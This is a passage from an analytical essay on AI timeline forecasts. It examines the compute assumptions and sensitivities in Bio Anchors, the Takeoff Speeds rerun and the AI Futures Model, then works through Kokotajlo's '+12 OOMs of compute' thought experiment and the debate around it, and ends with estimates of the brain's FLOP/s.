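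Using only the medium-horizon anchor does change the rest of the distribution, narrowing it to requirements from about 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP. In the full distribution, about 15% of the probability is on requirements below 10³¹ FLOP, which effective compute would pass in 2027 at the faster growth rate. That 15% comes from the lifetime anchor and the lower half of the short-horizon anchor. Without those anchors, TAI would arrive early only if the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were badly wrong. Removing the 20% on the evolution anchor and "none of these" would also remove most of the chance that TAI does not arrive this century.

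So the test supports the narrow conclusion that the median is insensitive to the outer anchors as long as they balance. That conclusion would not hold for anyone who moved weight in only one direction, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he shifted Cotra's distribution towards lower compute requirements.

### Growth rates entered as single values

Bio Anchors uses a wide probability distribution for the compute requirement, but within each scenario Cotra entered single values for the growth inputs, such as how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised this choice. Those inputs are uncertain too, so fixing them makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

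The example at the start of this section shows roughly how large the problem is. The calculation below uses the same averages and spreads, but with lognormal distributions, which rule out negative growth.

| | Growth fixed at 0.8 orders a year | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of waits | 11 to 20 years | 9 to 25 years |
| Chance of a wait under 10 years | 6% | 14% |
| Chance of a wait over 25 years | 1% | 10% |

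Fixing the growth rate moves the median wait by less than a year, but it cuts the chance of an early date by more than half and nearly eliminates the chance of a very late one. Hobbhahn's objection therefore matters most to people who use the forecast to judge the chance of an early or very late date.

Cotra's scenarios partly make up for this by allowing for other growth rates. But she didn't say how likely each scenario was, so a reader can't combine them into one distribution.

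### The 2025 rerun of the Takeoff Speeds model

In early 2025, a rerun of Davidson's model compared the effects of the two kinds of input. With Davidson's original settings, AI becomes able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. The rerun included two changes, first separately and then together.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
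| AGI requirement cut from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the research group AI Futures Project, reports a similar result. It says that updating Davidson's model for faster growth in compute and algorithms gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The growth update replaced the original 2.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute with Epoch AI's figure of about 12-fold. Most of the extra training compute comes from letting the share of chips used for training grow by 150% a year instead of 55%. For algorithms, the update kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and set the inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year, which reproduces Epoch AI's threefold yearly improvement (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

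The date depends on how many orders of magnitude are added each year, and by that measure the new pace is only 2.7 times faster, not five times faster as stated in the rerun. The "five times" figure is roughly right for the yearly growth factor, which is almost five times as large.

Alone, faster growth saves a little over five years and the lower requirement saves eight. Together they save only about eleven years, rather than more than thirteen, because each shortens the wait and leaves less for the other to save. Each assumption's share of the change therefore depends on which one changes first. The rerun attributes about half of the total change to faster growth, which is right if growth changes first. If the requirement changes first, faster growth contributes only three or four of the eleven years. Averaged over both orders, the lower requirement accounts for about 60% of the change.

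Dividing the cut in the requirement by the growth rate also fails to reproduce the model's results. A cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude should save 9.3 years at the old growth rate and 3.4 at the new one, but in the model it saves eight and six. The saving at the new rate is probably so large because Davidson lets training use at most 10% of the world's AI chips. Faster growth reaches that limit sooner, and physical compute then grows much more slowly. If the requirement is high, the last few orders of magnitude have to come during those slow years.

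Some inputs hardly affect the date. In the rerun, having semiconductor spending grow 40% a year instead of 19% after investors "wake up" made the transition finish only about four months sooner.

### How the rerun arrived at 2 × 10³² FLOP

The lower requirement does not come from biology. The rerun inferred it from what AI could already do in 2024, in three steps.

The rerun started with an estimate that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and its training data are public, but the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were guessed from the prices customers pay to use them.

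It then assumed that these models could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and applied Davidson's curve relating effective compute to automation. On that curve, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more. A model at 2.5% is about 0.6 orders of magnitude past the 1% mark, so it has about 5.4 to go. Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10⁵·⁴ gives a requirement of roughly 2 × 10³². The rerun counts efficiency gains from 2022, while Bio Anchors uses a 2020 scale. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, the requirement would be about nine times higher on the 2020 scale.

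The evidence for 2.5% is thin. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers did in four hours, although people gained far more from extra time. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. As a rough check, if a researcher costs $500,000 a year, automating 1% of the work is worth about $400 a month, which a company might well pay for AI tools.

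None of this measures a share of tasks weighted by economic value, which is what Davidson's model requires. Nobody has listed the tasks in AI research with the wages paid for each. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* described such quantities as "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today".

Even so, an error in the share would have a limited effect on the date. Interpolating on the same curve gives a requirement of 10³³ FLOP for a 1% share and about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for a 10% share. That difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude amounts to less than a year and a half at 12-fold annual growth.

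The extrapolation from a few per cent to all tasks is much more fragile. If going from 1% to 100% takes twelve orders of magnitude instead of six, which is possible according to the rerun, the requirement rises by about 5.4 orders and the date moves five years later at 12-fold annual growth. Observations of weak systems provide little evidence about how hard the last tasks are. Davidson drew the early part of the curve partly to make his model flexible, and he expects the true relationship to look different. The rerun also uses a share of AI research tasks to infer a requirement for the whole economy, and research may well be easier to automate than most work.

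The rerun discards the original estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP. Weighting both estimates equally, by averaging their exponents, would give about 10³⁴ FLOP and, at 12-fold growth, a date almost two years later than the rerun's. A compromise like this seems more reasonable than replacing the old estimate entirely, because the new one depends on the same uncertain gap as the old model.

### The rerun's own scenarios

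The rerun also switches whole sets of inputs:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks that 2024 models could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% of tasks | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Severe slowdown |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2035 |

These dates come from a spreadsheet that leaves out most of the feedback from AI to research and adds a speed-up by hand near the end. In the central scenario, that speed-up brings full automation forward by only one or two years, so feedback affects the date less here than the compute requirement does.

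The outer scenarios' dates are only nine years apart, even though their compute requirements differ by almost five orders of magnitude. The conservative scenario requires 10³⁵ FLOP, and the aggressive one requires about 2 × 10³⁰ by interpolation. One reason for the narrow range is that the aggressive date could not have been much earlier, since the rerun appeared in 2025 and no scenario could put AGI in the past.

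### What the AI Futures Model uses instead of a brain-based requirement

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model still compares the effective compute required with the supply, but it estimates the requirement by extrapolating performance on a benchmark. The group argues that trends in measured performance are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

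The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. METR's time horizon, measured in task length, has grown along with effective compute. The forecasters extend that relationship, guess how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and find the effective compute that matches it. The model then projects when developers will reach that level, given growth in compute and research staff and AI's help with research. Unlike Bio Anchors, the model draws its inputs at random in thousands of simulations.

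One of the two inputs that stand out in the time-horizon method is the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less effective compute than the last, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. His median for the Automated Coder is 2029 under that assumption, but moves to 2034 if he assumes steady exponential growth and changes nothing else. If he also assumes that time horizons keep doubling about every four months, the faster recent rate, the exponential version gives 2030.

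The other input is the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo wonders whether one month at an 80% success rate is enough or whether it takes 100 years. The longer figure is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at one doubling every four months. He also raises a common problem with changing one input at a time. He doubts that he should hold the required time horizon fixed while changing the shape of the trend, because both depend on how one interprets very long time horizons.

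Comparing the model with its predecessor shows what none of the three tests can detect. The group's earlier model, published in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat more capable system) in January 2027 with Lifland's median inputs. The new model gives December 2031. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the five-year change breaks down roughly as follows:

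| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

At least two of these changes are to the model's structure. The old version left out experiment compute and did not properly account for improvements becoming harder to find. It also had a programming error that overstated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. Drawing more random samples from the old inputs would not have revealed these problems, because every sample went through the same equations.

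Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He moved his 90th-percentile date much further, from 2062 to 2085.

### The 2026 update

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, because the time-horizon method depends heavily on inputs that nobody can settle. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

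A simplified version of the speed-up method has three inputs. Programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, and the forecasters assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. So u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028, well after the year the Takeoff Speeds rerun's aggressive scenario gave for automating everything.

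The group's update discusses several alternative values, and the formula shows how much each one matters:

| Input changed | Months until the Automated Coder (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 21 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 44 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Final speed-up of 32 | 25 |

The present speed-up matters most, and it is the only one of the three inputs that researchers could measure today. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's results, which METR thinks are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate their gains. A better study of programmers would narrow this range more than any argument about the final speed-up.

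The doubling time also relies on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up factor of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo raised this to 3.5 months because the newer model was above the long-term trend, and then to five months in deference to colleagues. If the surveys are badly biased, both inputs are wrong.

One reader objected that evidence about speed-ups might not show when a company could do without programmers, because a programmer who works 20 times as fast with AI may still be indispensable. The full model partly addresses this by calculating the final speed-up from the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but it has to assume how difficult the hardest tasks are.

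All three ways of setting the requirement give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and, as the group concedes, may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The three methods also share one projection of effective compute in the full model, so all three dates will be too early if data centres grow more slowly than the group expects.

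The group also has doubts about that shared quantity, effective compute. Its website has replaced it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, partly because the idea that a single amount of training compute determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

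## What researchers could have built with a trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021), who later worked on the AI Futures Model, disputed the compute requirement in Bio Anchors with a thought experiment. He imagined that computers suddenly became 10¹² times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth growing to match. Deep learning then develops over the next five years much as it really did, but on a far larger scale. DeepMind trains its StarCraft system and OpenAI trains its language model with 10³⁵ FLOP each instead of 10²³, and an ordinary academic project uses 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁰.

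He asked what researchers could build in this world, and how likely TAI would be to appear by the end of 2020. The second question is a concrete way of asking how much of Cotra's distribution should lie at or below 10³⁵ FLOP. The scenario's five years also fit her definition of the requirement, which allows researchers two to five years.

Nobody expects to have a trillion times more compute soon. One reader calculated that even computers running at the Landauer limit would need 2.8 times the electricity generated worldwide in 2022 to perform 10³⁵ FLOP, assuming a million bit erasures per operation.

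### Starting from a budget instead of a system

Each of Cotra's anchors is an estimate of the compute needed to reproduce a system or process in nature. But the compute requirement is set by whichever working method needs the least compute, so an estimate for one method gives an upper limit at best. Somebody who had that much compute might see an easier way to use it. For example, knowing that a brain-sized network with year-long data points would take 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP doesn't help much in judging whether 10³⁵ FLOP used differently would be enough.

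Starting from a budget also makes it natural to count several methods at once. If five projects are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If each of five projects has an independent probability p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^5. This is 50% when p is 13%, and 90% when p is 37%. A forecaster can therefore doubt every project and still expect at least one to work. However, the projects may not be independent, since one gap in researchers' understanding could make all five fail.

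### The five projects

Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, sketched five projects and gave each a rough budget:

| Project | Method | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | One brain-sized network learns to play thousands of video games | 10³⁰ FLOP per game × 30,000 games = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A huge language model works as a bureaucracy of calls to itself | 50,000 bureaucracies × 50,000 generations × 10⁸ calls × 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per call = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
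| Crystal Nights | Intelligence evolves in a virtual world | 10⁴¹ FLOP (Cotra's evolution anchor), cut a millionfold = 10³⁵ FLOP |
| Skunkworks | Software searches for better engineering designs | 10⁶ times more compute per simulation × 1,000 variants × 1,000 generations = 10¹² times more per problem |
| Neuromorph | Researchers select among simulated brains | 100,000 brains × 100,000 generations × 10²⁵ FLOP per brain = 10³⁵ FLOP |

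**OmegaStar** is a larger AlphaStar. The original had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee's brain has synapses. A network ten million times larger would be about the size of a human brain. Scaling AlphaStar's training compute by the same factor gives 10³⁰ FLOP for each game. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably an upper limit, because larger models tend to need less data to reach a given level. He estimates that all 30,000 games would take 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute budget, but 30,000 times 10³⁰ is 3 × 10³⁴, nearly a third. The remaining compute is used to predict text, images and video from the internet, and to chat with billions of people.

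The project depends on skills from games and prediction carrying over to the real world. One reader objected that a game takes thousands of actions, while a serious real-world plan might take billions. If the data needed grows in proportion, the compute requirement rises by six orders of magnitude, back to near Cotra's higher estimates. Kokotajlo expects a system to learn much of the long-range planning from training on many shorter games. They disagree about effective horizon length, and the thought experiment does little to settle that question.

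**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Both figures are almost six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. Extrapolations from GPT-3 suggested that four orders of magnitude would be enough to bring text prediction close to the best possible. The public then writes a library of functions for the model, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones or scoring a text for accuracy. A function that writes articles can call one that checks facts, which can call one that searches the web. With enough functions, the system could take in information, make plans and carry them out. Researchers would run 50,000 versions of it for 100 million calls each, keep the best, vary them and repeat.

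The compute estimate for this search has two errors, which a reader pointed out and Kokotajlo acknowledged. It uses six FLOP per parameter, the figure for training, but running a model takes only two, so this error triples the estimate. It also counts each call as a single token, when a useful call might involve a thousand. With both corrections, the search takes 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, 500 times the compute budget, so researchers could run about 100 generations within the budget instead of 50,000. They would also need a good test of which bureaucracies are best, and far more data than anyone had collected for GPT-3.

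**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, has to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which he thinks might save one or two orders of magnitude. Researchers could also reduce the resources the animals need to grow big brains, let parents pass on part of what they had learned, and stop wasteful contests such as the one for larger antlers. They could breed directly for intelligence, such as by scattering puzzles that dispense food when an animal solves them. These ideas are sensible, but he estimates the saving only for the first, which leaves four or five orders of magnitude unaccounted for. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier estimated evolution's compute at between 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ FLOP, so the saving needed could range from a thousandfold to ten quadrillionfold.

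**Skunkworks** would scale up the kind of evolutionary search that NASA once used to design antennas for a small spacecraft. On a mock-up of the craft, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally, and the evolved antennas took less work to design. With a trillion times more compute, engineers could simulate rocket engines or molecular machines in far more detail and search through a million designs for each.

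Kokotajlo wasn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal. A reader who worked in aerospace said that he was often held up by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. More compute does not supply such data. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but replied that simulations are already useful and would become more so. Skunkworks is also the only project that need not produce a generally capable AI. It would have to transform the world through the things it designed.

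In **Neuromorph**, researchers scan a person's brain, fill in whatever the scan misses with plausible guesses, and simulate the result for a year. The simulation probably produces gibberish at first, so they adjust the guesses and try again, ten billion times in all. The aim is any brain-like system that can learn, so it doesn't matter if the person's memories and character are lost. The simulation uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed mathematical description of how a neuron fires, which takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. That comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a whole brain, and somewhat less than 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year.

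### From 50% to 80%

Cotra's median is near 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies a 50% chance of TAI in this scenario. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%. Based only on his own view of the five projects, he would have said 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's judgment. He could imagine all five failing only if TAI needs some special mental structure so rare that even simulated evolution would miss it.

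His 99% is about the chance that at least one of the five projects would succeed if they were independent. He gave even Neuromorph, which he rated the least promising, more than a 50% chance. Five independent projects with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success about 97% of the time, and his estimates were higher.

He worked out what a higher answer would do to Cotra's dates, using 80% as the example. The probability at or below 10³⁵ FLOP then rises from 50% to 80%, so 30 percentage points have to move there from higher requirements. Suppose they spread out in proportion to the probability already there. Of the original 50 points, 30 belonged to requirements below Cotra's 30% mark, which is 60% of them. So 60% of the new points, or 18, also land below that mark, and

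30 + 18 = 48.

The amount of compute at Cotra's old 30% mark is now at the 48% mark, almost the new median. In her spreadsheet, developers reach that amount shortly after 2040 and the old median shortly after 2050, so the median date moves about ten years earlier.

Multiplying the probability of each compute requirement below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6 also raises Cotra's best-guess chance of TAI by 2036 from 18% to 29%. Kokotajlo's own answer of 90% gives a multiplier of 1.8, which raises the chance to 32%.

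He called the ten years a conservative estimate for two reasons. First, he had used 80%, although his own answer was 90%. Second, the proportional method multiplies probabilities just below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6 and those just above by 0.4, so the density suddenly drops to a quarter of its value. Nobody has a reason to think that 10³⁴·⁹ FLOP is four times as likely to be the requirement as 10³⁵·¹. A believable distribution would start to fall earlier and put more probability on lower requirements, which would bring the median forward further.

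Kokotajlo had tried other changes in Cotra's spreadsheet before settling on this one. Letting computing get cheaper at its historical pace, which Cotra expected to slow, moved the median only to about 2045. He concluded that the biggest point of disagreement was the probability that less than 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. That was a fair reading of the spreadsheet in 2021, but growth in effective compute also depends on algorithmic progress, and estimates of that later changed by much more than the hardware price estimates.

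Kokotajlo's ten-year change in the median date also depends on compute growing slowly. In Davidson's comparison, lowering the requirement in Bio Anchors from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP brought the forecast forward by seven years, so a ten-year change corresponds to roughly four orders of magnitude. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers gain four orders of magnitude in about four years. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo about the projects but uses this faster rate should therefore expect a much smaller change than he calculated.

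### Where the extra probability belongs

Three researchers who reviewed the post together found the projects worrying at 10³⁵ FLOP. They first thought the argument depended on developers soon getting twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, which Kokotajlo had not claimed. They then raised a better objection, that the examples show what might work with twelve extra orders of magnitude but give no reason to raise expectations for six.

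If all 30 points belong just below 10³⁵ FLOP, the median requirement doesn't change and the date stays at about 2050. The ten-year change comes from spreading the points in proportion.

One of the three explained the problem with a game of two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the player learns that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is ruled out, and scores of 1 and 2 are equally likely because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%. Evidence that brute force works with twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute could likewise have no bearing on whether some trick works with four.

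Kokotajlo argued that the case for twelve orders of magnitude more compute being enough for transformative AI is nearly as strong for eleven, and nearly as strong again for ten, so it would be strange to concentrate the probability just below twelve. He thought someone who is 80% confident that twelve would be enough should be at least 50% confident in nine and 25% confident in six.

He is right about the pile-up, but the case weakens quickly with less compute. With six extra orders of magnitude, researchers could simulate 10,000 brain-years instead of ten billion. Simulated evolution would have to be a trillion times more efficient than nature, and by his estimate OmegaStar would need more compute than that to play its first game. Some spreading is justified, though probably less at the low end than proportional scaling implies.

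Small differences in these answers can still change a forecast. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had discussed the post with Kokotajlo, gave a 65% chance that twelve orders of magnitude more compute would be enough for transformative AI, and a 25% chance that six would. A straight line between those figures crosses 50% near ten orders of magnitude, or about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Kokotajlo entered that requirement in the online version of the Takeoff Speeds model and got a 50% chance of runaway technological growth by 2033.

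### The worm that nobody had simulated

In a comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had done Neuromorph for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, if it would work for people. Simulating the worm's neurons for a day with the same neuron model takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, so 100 generations of 100 worms take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Shah put the cost at about $3.

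Kokotajlo replied that small brains may be harder to simulate per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could specify each one individually. A human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain, which must rely on more general rules. He also suspected that the worm researchers were trying to copy a real animal faithfully, whereas Neuromorph needs only something that works.

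Shah accepted that worms might be harder, but a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. Kokotajlo conceded that the difference was probably not much larger, perhaps a thousandfold. Shah's argument about cost was clearly stronger. However, neither had studied the literature on worms. A 2005 attempt had used an evolutionary search to find settings that produced some wormlike behaviour, and they couldn't say whether this already counted as a success.

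Shah worried more that the plan doesn't specify details such as how neurons should connect or how signals should reach them. He expected many more gaps to turn up once someone tried it. Picking answers at random would produce gibberish forever, and searching through all the combinations would use up the compute budget. He had similar doubts about the other four projects. People rarely design things as well as evolution does, and evolution's version takes a lot of compute, so copying it with current technology could easily take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude.

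One former neuroscientist disagreed. This person was confident that an existing project to simulate a brain in detail would succeed with a trillion times more compute, and that simplified brain models could succeed with a much smaller increase.

Researchers' failure so far to emulate a worm's nervous system is good evidence against Neuromorph. Kokotajlo could drop that project without weakening his argument much, since he has four others. The objection about details is more serious because it applies to all five. If the projects share a cause of failure, multiplying their separate chances of failing overstates the chance that at least one succeeds.

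### More compute and then what?

A later reviewer of the post praised the idea of starting from a budget but found the examples unconvincing. The reviewer argued that they describe the inputs and leave the reader to assume that the results would be extraordinary. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to using much more compute for engineering simulations, with no explanation of what that would make possible.

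The reviewer made the same point about Amp(GPT-7) with a smaller version. Researchers could have run this kind of search with GPT-3, using about 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls for each run. By Kokotajlo's formula, the search would have taken less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, under a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. If 1,600 generations are too few to achieve anything important, it is hard to say why 50,000 would be enough. Both numbers sound large, but nobody knows how either relates to ability.

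Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more for the projects. He could have cited trends in how performance improves with scale, or explained how a bureaucracy of calls combines the strengths of neural networks and ordinary software. He left this out partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. He said his main purpose was to show people what they were disagreeing about, and he had hoped readers would explain why particular designs would fail.

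The criticism is correct. The thought experiment gives readers a vivid way to consult their own intuitions about 10³⁵ FLOP, but it provides no measurements that would persuade someone whose intuitions differ. When Kokotajlo polled readers, he was surprised that nearly all who answered agreed with him. However, people who enjoy answering such a poll are not a random sample, and he soon met several people who gave lower figures.

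### Why twelve orders might not be enough

After those conversations Kokotajlo drew up his own list of ways in which twelve orders could fall short, and attached rough odds to them.

Performance might stop improving predictably with scale. That would hurt the language model and perhaps the game player, but not the projects based on evolution, engineering or simulated brains. He gave a 15% chance that two of the projects fail and a 30% chance that the others then fail too, so the chance that all of them fail is 4.5%. Raising the first figure to 40% would raise the chance of total failure to only 12%.

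Cotra's approach to horizon length might also be right and apply to every training method. Twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute would then be enough for impressive chatbots and medium-horizon tasks, but the tasks that transform an economy would have long horizons. Cotra estimated that training for those would require about 10³⁸ FLOP. Kokotajlo gave this scenario a 10% probability. He reserved another 5% for problems he had not thought of, and counted a shortage of data in that 5%.

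Together these brought his answer down from 90% to 80%. Some people he talked to also arrived at 80% but then cut it to 50%, reasoning that everything turns out to be harder than it looks. He kept his at 80% because he thought the wish to seem respectable and avoid strange conclusions biases people at least as strongly toward low estimates.

The revision to 80% affects his calculation of dates. His answer now matches the figure he had used as an example, so his first reason for calling the ten-year change conservative no longer applies. His reason based on the cliff at 10³⁵ FLOP still applies.

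Kokotajlo's 10% for horizon length looks low. Cotra gave 15% to the long-horizon anchor and another 20% to requirements at or above the evolution anchor. Kokotajlo's total of 20% for everything above 10³⁵ FLOP depends heavily on his confidence that training on short tasks will be enough for long ones, which is mostly an assumption in the five projects.

### How fast developers would cross the twelve orders

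Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked how the conclusion could hold regardless of how fast training compute grows. Training compute had recently grown extremely fast, but the trend seemed to have stalled. If the fast trend continued, Demski reasoned, adding twelve orders of magnitude would be like jumping ahead about twelve years. If growth returned to the older rate of one order of magnitude every six or seven years, the same increase would take about 75 years, and people would learn little about the near future from the thought experiment.

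Kokotajlo answered that the post was about how much compute TAI needs, and that the pace is a separate question. On the pace, he and Cotra both assumed something like the older rate plus a large increase in spending. As he recalled her forecast, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, better algorithms would contribute about as much as the falling price, and higher spending would add a one-time gain of up to five orders of magnitude. Over thirty years the price would halve twelve times, a gain of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Adding another 3.6 for algorithms and five for spending gives 12.2, so Cotra's projection covers twelve orders of magnitude by about 2050.

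The same calculation explains Kokotajlo's prediction for 2030. He said TAI would come by then if six extra orders of magnitude of compute were enough with the ideas of 2020, and probably even if it took eight. On Cotra's assumptions, ten years of cheaper compute and better algorithms supply 2.4 orders. Higher spending could add up to five more, and developers would need 3.6 of those to reach six. The maximum of 7.4 is slightly short of eight, but Kokotajlo expected faster progress than Cotra did and thought spending could reach a trillion dollars by about 2030.

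As of October 2026, the supply of compute has stayed well ahead of his claim. Developers have now reached roughly six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Projecting from Grok 4, they would reach eight orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in late 2027 if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and in late 2029 if it grows 3.6-fold.

Transformative AI has not arrived, which is weak evidence so far that six orders of magnitude more compute is not enough. The evidence is weak partly because researchers may need a few years to learn how to use the compute. Much of the increase also comes from better algorithms for training neural networks, which do little for a project that simulates neurons or rocket engines. Grok 4 used only 3.2 orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-3, so nobody has yet been able to try most of Kokotajlo's projects with even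 six extra orders of magnitude.

His claim will be hard to refute because it is conditional. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, he can conclude that six orders of magnitude were not enough.

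## Arguments from the brain that far less compute is enough

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and reaches adult ability after a few decades of experience. Some researchers conclude that training AGI should take about as much compute as one brain uses while growing up, which could be a trillion times less than the middle of Cotra's distribution. Their case depends on how fast the brain computes and whether one lifetime is the right thing to count, and they also need to explain why nobody has built such a system yet.

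### How fast the brain computes

Cotra took her figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain from Joe Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

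Carlsmith used four methods, some of them in more than one version:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex (high-end assumptions) | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
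| Limit | Minimum energy needed to erase a bit, at 20 watts | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gave the mechanistic method the most weight. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Simple models of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron take about one FLOP per signal, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Brains also use slower chemical signals and other mechanisms, but he doubted that these would add much to the total.

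The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. An efficient image classifier takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex is busy classifying images and how much more compute a program would need to do it as well as a person. He called these guesses "very made-up". His middle values, 1% of the visual cortex and 100 times more compute, give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

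The limit method's upper bound is less certain than its basis in physics suggests, because the brain may not erase bits the way a computer does when it performs a FLOP. The communication estimates, which Carlsmith did not check, compare how quickly brains and computers move information.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and put the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He found the reasons to go below his mechanistic range more convincing than the reasons to go above it. That range alone covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in Cotra's formula for the compute requirement. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that is a difference of seven years in the forecast date.

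All these figures are for running a system that already exists, which takes far less compute than training one.

### AGI on a gaming computer

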